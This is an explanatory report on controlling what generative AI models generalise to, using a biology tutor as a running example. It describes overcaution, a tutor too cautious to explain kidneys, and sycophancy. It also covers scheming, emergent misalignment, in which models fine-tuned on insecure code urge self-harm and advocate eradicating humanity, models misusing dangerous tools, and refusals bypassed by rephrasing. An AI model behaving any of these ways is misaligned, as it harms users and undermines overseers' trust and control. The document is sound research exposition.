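# Controlling what generative AI models generalise to

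## What it means to control generalisation

A generative AI model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and uses them to produce text, images, sound or computer code. It generalises when it applies what it learned in training to inputs that were not in its training data. Every useful model must do this, because users ask questions that no training text contains word for word. To control generalisation, developers specify the domains in which a model should perform and those in which it should not, then look for ways to train, alter or restrict the model accordingly.

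For example, a company that wants to sell a biology tutor might train a model on medical textbooks and journals because they contain a lot of biology, such as how cells divide, how a virus enters a cell and how kidneys filter blood. The company does not want the tutor to diagnose patients or recommend doses. Biology is the intended domain and medicine is the unintended one, but the model learns both from the same pages.

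### How developers train a generative model

Most research on controlling generalisation deals with large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

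The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the network. At the start of training the weights are close to arbitrary, so the predictions are bad. For each token of training text, the software computes a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.8, if the next word was "all", and −ln 0.08, about 2.5, if it was "that".

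The software then computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight moves a small step the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Training repeats this step over a huge amount of text. The rule contains nothing specific to biology or medicine, and any change that lowers the loss on the training text satisfies it.

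Developers apply the procedure in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in order. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast and varied body of text, and the result is a base model. The model learns much more than grammar from this text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it learns from a sentence listing roses, dahlias and peonies and ending in "flowers" that all three are flowers, and that it may learn to associate professors with men from many sentences of the form "the professor said that he", although no developer set out to teach this.

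Fine-tuning then continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images or a few hundred thousand questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and updates to the model make outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

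Two tools that limit how far this later training moves a model recur below. The first is an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can train, attach and remove. In the common form, LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and only the adapter changes (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*). A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries, but a LoRA adapter of rank 8 represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids with about 65,000 entries between them.

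The other tool is the KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before the current stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. An answer whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 contributes ln 4, about 1.4, each time it is sampled. The penalty is needed because the reward usually comes from a learned and imperfect scorer, and a model trained only to maximise reward may exploit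 the scorer's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026. Its use for controlling generalisation is limited because it applies to the prompts used in training and gives no guarantee about behaviour on other kinds of prompts.

After training, an operator can still steer a model without changing its weights by using a system prompt, which contains instructions and background that the model receives before the user's first message. The tutor's system prompt might include instructions to answer questions about biology and decline questions about patients.

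### Intended domains and the two ways to miss them

For decades, researchers tested generalisation by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 400 papers, explains that this stopped being enough because models with very high scores on such splits later failed when the topic, genre or source of the text changed. Researchers therefore distinguish between in-domain inputs, which are of the kind the model was trained on, and out-of-domain inputs, which are of other kinds.

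This distinction is independent of the one between intended and unintended domains, though the two are easy to confuse. For the biology tutor, a question about insulin doses is in-domain but unintended, since medical text often discusses them. A question about photosynthesis is out-of-domain because medical text rarely discusses plants, yet the company wants the tutor to answer it well.

In its simplest form, as Shilov and colleagues describe it, the aim is for a model to do well on one set of data, the retain set, and badly on another, the forget set. A developer can fail because the model does badly on the retain set or because it does well on the forget set.

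A model that generalises too little fails on inputs it should handle. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to judge how two sentences relate logically, for instance whether one follows from the other. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a 2022 model family, learned from 128 examples and reached 96.1% accuracy on new examples from the same dataset. It scored 86.0% on a second dataset for the same task and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. Newer and larger models would no doubt do better, but the results still show that a good score on one outside test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

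The opposite failure is generalising too far, as when the tutor, asked about a rash, names a steroid and a dose. Models can generalise habits as well as knowledge. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data produces harmful behaviour across many unrelated subjects.

### Capability and propensity

Either a capability or a propensity can spread. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a model can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Knowing virology is a capability. A model has it if it can answer hard questions about viruses when made to try, even if it never otherwise brings up the subject. Flattering users, or sycophancy, is a propensity. Almost any language model can write flattery on request, so the useful measure is how often it does so unasked. This report uses "trait"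 for either.

The difference matters for measurement. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the usual model of test scores, in which the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the ability of the test taker:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the rise, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a band. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than a model with a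 moderate attitude to risk, which chooses the $30 option.

So a developer who wants less of a capability in some domain can push in one direction, but can overshoot when adjusting a propensity. Eliminating a tutor's flattery may be fine, but making the tutor so cautious that it won't explain how kidneys work makes it useless. Progress on capability also doesn't ensure good propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests in which models under pressure have access to dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe conduct. One result suggests that good conduct can be shallow. When the tools' names no longer revealed the risk, the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini misused them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

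### Four states that can look alike

Suppose the tutor fails every medical question in a test. The company might have caused this in any of four ways, and we cannot tell which from the test score alone.

| State of the medical capability | What the company did | What may remain in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Cut the passages on diagnosis and treatment before training | Whatever the cut missed, and whatever follows from the biology |
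| Learned in a removable part | Let medical passages change only a reserved group of weights, then deleted that group | Medical knowledge that leaked into the other weights |
| Learned and then erased | Trained on everything, then trained further to destroy the medical knowledge | Often enough for a quick recovery |
| Learned but not shown | Trained the model to decline, or told it to in the system prompt | All of it |

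The states differ in how easily the capability can reappear. A model that merely declines to give medical advice may give it when a user rephrases the question or puts it in a fictional story. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such tricks defeated refusal training. They also cite studies of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability. In those studies the knowledge came back, sometimes after fine-tuning on unrelated material.

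The same researchers also measured how fast a lost capability returns, using a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reversed the subjects' roles from the tutor example, so biology was the subject to remove and medicine was one of its neighbours. They fine-tuned each version of the model on biology and counted the tokens it needed to match the loss of a model trained normally on biology. A model treated with RMU, an established unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million. A model that had also missed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million, as did a model whose biology knowledge was stored in a reserved part that the researchers had deleted. This suggests that deleting a reserved part is close to never training on the subject, and that unlearning afterwards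 is much less effective. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and loss on encyclopedia articles is only a proxy for the skills that worry people.

Neighbouring subjects complicate all four states. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses the same division of Wikipedia and puts medicine, chemistry and earth science in a separate category, adjacent to biology, rather than with everything else the model should keep. The problem is acute for the tutor's developers, because a model that understands how penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls already knows part of what it needs to treat an infection. No filter or deletion can cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the subject itself has no clear boundary between them.

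Which state is good enough depends on who might try to get around it. A model that reliably declines may be enough for a company that doesn't want its AI tutor to embarrass it. But declining is not enough to withhold knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous if anyone can download the model's weights and retrain it.

### Why people want this control

The second case, misuse, gets the most attention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But doctors and vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced models, asks for methods that cut biosecurity risk "without unduly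 reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It acknowledges that such precise methods take more technical effort than blunter ones.

A more ordinary reason to control generalisation is that a product should do only its intended job. Models still invent facts and give misleading advice, and a company can test a biology tutor on biology far more thoroughly than on everything a user might type. Developers also want to teach a model one thing without unintentionally changing its character. A few writers go further and propose limiting how general AI systems become.

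In November 2025 the AI safety researcher Daniel Tan published a research agenda, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, with the broader aim of finding all the causes that drive generalisation and controlling it by acting on them. Several policies, meaning rules for what to do with each input, may reach a similar loss in training. Tan asks which of them a language model tends to learn by default, and calls this tendency its "generalization propensity".

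Tan argues that controlling generalisation matters because training can never cover every situation a model will meet in use, and because some bad policies are hard to detect from behaviour. One example is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. If models tended towards good policies by default, developers would have a fallback. Tan proposes pairing a narrow training signal with a test for a broader trait, then changing the training to see whether the trait changes too. Possible changes include filtering the pretraining data and confining what the model learns from certain examples to certain weights. Tan also wants to know how these measures interact, since filtering might work by itself but make the model harder to align afterwards.

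The agenda is a plan and reports no results. A commenter raised a fair doubt about whether scheming is the same sort of thing as an inductive bias, which is machine learning's term for a learner's built-in preference among solutions and usually describes something much more elementary. The person who replied accepted the point, preferred to study the high-level tendencies directly by experiment, and added that people may want broad generalisation for capabilities but not for some other things a model learns. The biology tutor needs a finer distinction, because its makers want one capability to spread from human cells to plants but not to patients.

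## Why training data do not settle how a model generalises

Suppose the company behind the biology tutor fine-tunes a model on 50,000 biology questions, each with a good answer. A model that answers every question expertly will have a low loss on this dataset. So will one that answers biology questions and declines all others, and one that answers biology questions correctly but makes up medical advice. The dataset contains no medical questions, so the loss is the same for all three, and something other than the data determines which one the company gets.

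Researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used the idea, already familiar in machine learning, to explain why many models pass their tests and then fail in use. They define a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training domain. The usual test on held-out data can't distinguish these models because it uses the same kind of input as training.

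D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. But the model predicts that about 48% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In their simulations, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the software happened to start its search.

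The same thing happens with real data. The researchers built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so each model could use a different variant from each cluster with little effect on its accuracy for the mostly British people in the training data. Accuracy varied far more for people outside that population, and the models' rankings in the two populations were only weakly correlated (0.135). The researchers also retrained neural networks for images, language and health records, changing little more than the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. These changes altered how the networks behaved on tests outside the training domain.

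Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of a misleading pattern in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier whose training data favoured the wrong solution, which was to rely on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. When a problem is underspecified, the data don't favour any particular solution, and training may miss a good one that is available.

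When several generalisations fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one trained from scratch. The paper is about human and machine cognition in general, but this point applies directly to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that can already behave in a great many ways, some much easier to reach than others.

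### Training as selection among policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, turned this picture into a formula. They treat a language model as a mixture of N policies, each of which may behave differently on different kinds of input:

π_w(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. It is as if the model drew one policy at random, with probabilities w₁ to w_N, and then answered as that policy would. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers η into positive shares that add up to 1:

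w_i = e^(η_i) / (e^(η_1) + … + e^(η_N))

In this idealised version, reinforcement learning can change the numbers η but not the policies themselves. Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture, w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. Following the gradient of R then gives

rate of change of η_i = w_i(r_i − R)

A policy gains weight if its training reward is above the current average and loses weight if it is below. With two equally weighted policies that earn 0.6 and 0, the average is 0.3, so the first policy's weight η rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's falls at the same rate. The average then rises towards 0.6 as the first policy gains weight. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, for any number of policies, every policy with less than the highest training reward eventually loses all its weight.

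The proof guarantees nothing about other inputs, because r_i is an average over training tasks only. The equation stays the same however badly policy i behaves on those inputs.

The researchers' second result concerns underspecification, which arises when policies tie for the highest reward. If one of two tied policies starts with more weight, its lead grows throughout training. This happens because a policy's weight is proportional to 1/v_i, where v_i = e^(−η_i), and the difference between the tied policies' values of v stays constant while both values shrink. If the values start at 1 and 1.5, the first policy has one and a half times the weight of the second. Once both have fallen by 0.9, to 0.1 and 0.6, it has six times the weight, even though the two policies earn the same reward.

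It is not known how far one policy's lead over an equally good one can grow. The growth also depends on the training method, since under a variant called natural gradient ascent the ratio between equally good policies stays fixed. The choice of how to update the weights can therefore affect which policy dominates.

### The same questions under two labels

To test whether a real language model would behave like the formula, Barzdukas and colleagues trained one to follow two policies. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" above multiple-choice science questions. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and the other, Bob, does the reverse. Every answer starts with the name of the active policy. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts split evenly between the two policies. Afterwards the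 model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

Then they applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the name the model used. The model still learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Gemma scored before this training. Its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions came from the same test. Training under label B instead produced the same pattern with the labels swapped.

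If the share of Alice answers doubles, accuracy under label A should roughly double too, but it did not in these results. The researchers traced the discrepancy to their test, in which the model always gave its most probable output. This exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The result held for three other models. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, went from 46.4% to 91.8% under the trained label and from 44.3% to 0% under the other. The result also held without artificial labels. In another version, Alice answered science questions and refused reading comprehension questions, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 36.5% to 0%.

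Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial", which limits what can be concluded from them. They put both policies into the model and left out the obvious third one, which answers under either label. The experiment shows that reward in one domain can destroy performance in another without any loss of ability, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens without a deliberate setup.

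### Emergent misalignment

A less contrived case appeared in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without a warning. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

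They also made two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other, "educational-insecure", keeps the insecure code but changes the requests so that users explicitly ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests.

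The secure control rules out the simplest explanation, that any fine-tuning on code has this effect. The educational control is more interesting because the assistant's answers are identical to those in the harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for flawed code, the request explains the answer, and the assistant need not have bad intent. Without the request, the same code fits an assistant that wants to harm its users, and such an assistant would also give bad answers on other subjects.

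Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code in four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
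| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score in every model family. Secure code also lowered it in the two Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points, so some of their decline probably comes from the fine-tuning itself. The models probably did not simply become worse at everything, because Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

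Fine-tuning a model on bad advice, like fine-tuning it on bad code, can make it give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a model, fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Each version answered 168 prompts outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%.

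We shouldn't read too much into any single misalignment rate because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, it depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and leaves out items that overlap with the subject of the fine-tuning. They applied it to eight models and thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. The effect is therefore real, but models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

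Giving a legitimate educational reason for the insecure code evidently limited the spread of misalignment in GPT-4.1 but did not prevent it, so the educational control was less clean than it first seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in text about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

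### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. That behaviour would fit the training data, and most people would have predicted it. In a 2026 analysis, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than this narrow kind.

Some independent evidence supports this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a narrow fine-tuning run towards a different solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets the step size at each stage of training. They found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't prove that no such solution exists, and they searched on only one narrow task. Still, if the narrow solution were easy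 to reach, some of these schedules would probably have reached it.

The mixture formula suggests one way this could happen. A broadly harmful policy and a narrowly harmful one fit the training data equally well, so the one that starts with more weight ends up with more. Many researchers think pretraining gives the broad policy that advantage. On this view, which Costa and Vicente set out, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its pretraining text, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters, who behave badly in general. Other researchers found some direct support for this inside the networks. They identified a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and turning it up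 or down made emergent misalignment stronger or weaker.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal representations of 822 test prompts and measured how far each was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give less harmful answers to the more distant prompts. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. A model told in its prompt to play an evil character showed no such pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona.

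The form of the data also affects how a model generalises. In one study, researchers rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In one model, fine-tuning on medical advice and on financial advice changed the activations in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned.

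Costa and Vicente amend the persona account differently. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. They conclude that the training damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters and also makes its default character nastier. But training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so more than half of the increase occurs without harmful data.

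A shift towards malicious characters would explain why training on bad code leads to bad advice rather than, say, bad spelling, while distance from the training data helps to explain which prompts are most affected. The persona account could be right about the kind of behaviour that spreads even if the shift is not a single switch. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved because each explanation rests on its own mix of models, datasets and training settings. Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples, but the speed of the recovery depended largely on a difference in answer length.

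### A habit that spread through ChatGPT

Harmless traits can spread in much the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's staff noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt includes an instruction to use playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

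The mentions of goblins and gremlins came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

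Developers had clearly marked the intended domain in the training data, but the trait still spread beyond it. The reward did not penalise mentioning goblins elsewhere, so a model that mentioned them everywhere scored as well as one that did so only when playing the nerdy persona. OpenAI reconstructed this explanation after the fact and had no parallel model trained without the reward for comparison.

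Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since studied the habit under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt at a time and tested them under others. They did the same for sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on programming tests, with 15 training prompts for each behaviour. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under some other prompts hardly spread. The further the training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

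The correlation might have some other cause, so the researchers also intervened. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt just as it would by default, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The first step reduced how much higher the sycophancy rate was under the playful prompt than under the others, from 26 percentage points to 5.6. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness to the default persona is clearly not the only influence on how far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts.

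### Whether more data would fix it

A shortage of data is part of the problem, but more data help only when they cover situations in which the competing solutions differ. If the tutor's makers added medical questions with polite refusals to their 50,000 examples, a model that answers everything would no longer fit the data. With case counts from near the peak of the epidemic, forecasters could tell which of the two forecasts was right. Another 50,000 biology questions, however, would fit the tutor's possible policies equally well, and more counts from the first days would add almost nothing to the forecast.

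Research on variety in training data supports this distinction. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their networks learned a general way to look up relevant content when the data were varied, but uniform data led them to learn a shortcut based on position, which failed on new kinds of input. The switch between the two was abrupt. However, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which tests small language models on grammar rules that children learn from little evidence, found that giving the models more direct evidence of the rules did not substantially improve how they generalised. These models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters, so the finding may not apply to large ones.

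Barzdukas and colleagues tested broader training with six labels and twenty policies, each of which answers questions under three labels and refuses under the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F brought accuracy on those labels to about 60%, but accuracy on B, C and E stayed at zero. They then replaced the labels with years to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks. The planted policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 made the 2026 policy dominant, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero.

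That last result is less damning than it sounds, because none of the planted policies could answer a question from 2027, and reweighting them could not have produced one that did. A real model would probably have a policy that ignores the date, which would fit the training data as well as the policy that stops at 2026. Its chance of prevailing would then depend on its initial weight, which more questions from 2026 would not correct.

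Developers can only add distinguishing examples for differences they have thought of. Dubiński and colleagues found, for instance, that diluting harmful data with harmless conversations can leave the bad behaviour intact in contexts that resemble the harmful data. OpenAI included the word "goblin" in an early check only because a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and asked for it. By the time the company found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's outputs, and developers then use some of those outputs as training data. In such a loop, collecting more data of the same kind can strengthen the habit.

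## Measuring and predicting how far a behaviour spreads

OpenAI learned how far its models' goblin habit had spread only after users had seen it. To predict such spread before release, developers first need a way to measure it. A behaviour can spread across subjects, as when a model that learned to give reckless medical advice also gives reckless advice about wiring a house. It can also spread across contexts, as when a model trained under one system prompt behaves the same way under another.

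### From one subject to another

Suppose a company fine-tunes two models on bad medical advice. One then gives unsafe DIY advice 40% of the time and the other 20%. The bad behaviour may have spread less in the second model, or that model may have learned less from the medical data. We can't tell which from the DIY rate alone, so a measure of spread has to relate it to the rate of bad advice on medical questions.

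In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared such rates across more than a thousand fine-tuning runs. They used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two personas, meaning consistent patterns of behaviour that a few words can describe. For the "unsafe" persona, they trained models on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. In one training example, a beginner asks which skateboard trick to try first, and the answer recommends big flights of stairs and no protective gear. For the "sycophant" persona, they trained models on legal or medical conversations in which the assistant warmly agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Another language model judged the answers.

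Rates are awkward to compare directly because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that is already unsafe 95% of the time can get only 5 percentage points worse, however strong the effect of training. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, removes these limits. It converts a rate into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, a rise of 10 percentage points is a step of 0.25 if it starts from 50% and 1.10 if it starts from 89%.

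We can imagine that each prompt has a threshold for an unsafe answer, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. Training pushes the model towards unsafe answers, and the model answers unsafely when the push exceeds the prompt's threshold. The probit of the unsafe rate is then the size of the push.

On this scale, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two rates lie close to a straight line:

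Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The slope β gives the extra push in the other subject for each unit of push in the training subject. The intercept α fixes the height of the line. When the in-domain rate is 50%, its probit is 0, so the out-of-domain rate is Φ(α), where Φ converts a point on the bell curve back into a rate. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so the researchers add half a count to the number of unsafe answers and one to the total.)

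When the models are trained on medicine and tested on DIY, a single line accounts for 97% of the variation in the transformed DIY rate across all five models. The figure is at least 90% for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. The idea comes from research on classifiers, where John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy on new kinds of data follows a similar line. The fit is more surprising here because the models differ in size, maker and design, and one isn't a transformer.

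Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and low-rank LoRA adapters are common ways to restrain fine-tuning, but they mostly moved models along the same line, as did changes to the learning rate and the length of training. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, neither varying the weight decay nor replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changed the slope for any pair of subjects by more than 0.13. A developer could use these settings to reduce unsafe DIY advice, but mainly by making the model learn less from the medical data.

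### How well the line predicts

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether each line could predict a new model by fitting it to four of the five models and predicting the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero.

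The typical errors for the two personas are much closer than their R² values, at 9.9 percentage points for sycophancy and 10.1 for unsafe advice. Part of the gap in R² is therefore probably due to the unsafe rates varying less, which lowers R² for the same size of error. Predictions with errors of about ten points can separate a model with a serious problem from one without, but they are far too imprecise to certify that a model gives dangerous advice less than 1% of the time.

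Some models also depart from the common line. After training on extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Anyone who calibrated on those four would have overestimated how quickly unsafe medical advice rises in OLMo.

The choice of judge and instructions affects the rates much more than the slopes. When the researchers scored the same 547,156 answers with two sets of instructions, 25.4% were rated unsafe under their own and 4.3% under the stricter ones from the original study of emergent misalignment. Yet the medical-to-DIY slope stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 across three combinations of judge and instructions. The slope is therefore a better basis than the raw rate for comparing studies.

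### Training only the late layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models have between 28 and 64. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope depends on which layers are trained. They repeated the experiments at different depths, each time training three consecutive layers and freezing the rest. When they trained on medical data and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

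The table converts these slopes into rates, using illustrative intercepts. For example, a medical rate of 90% has a probit of 1.28. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −0.5, the DIY probit is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which is a DIY rate of 62%.

| Unsafe rate on medical questions | DIY rate, early layers (slope 0.63, intercept −0.5) | DIY rate, late layers (slope 0.37, intercept −0.5) | DIY rate, late layers (slope 0.37, intercept −1.0) |
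|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 16% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% | 30% |

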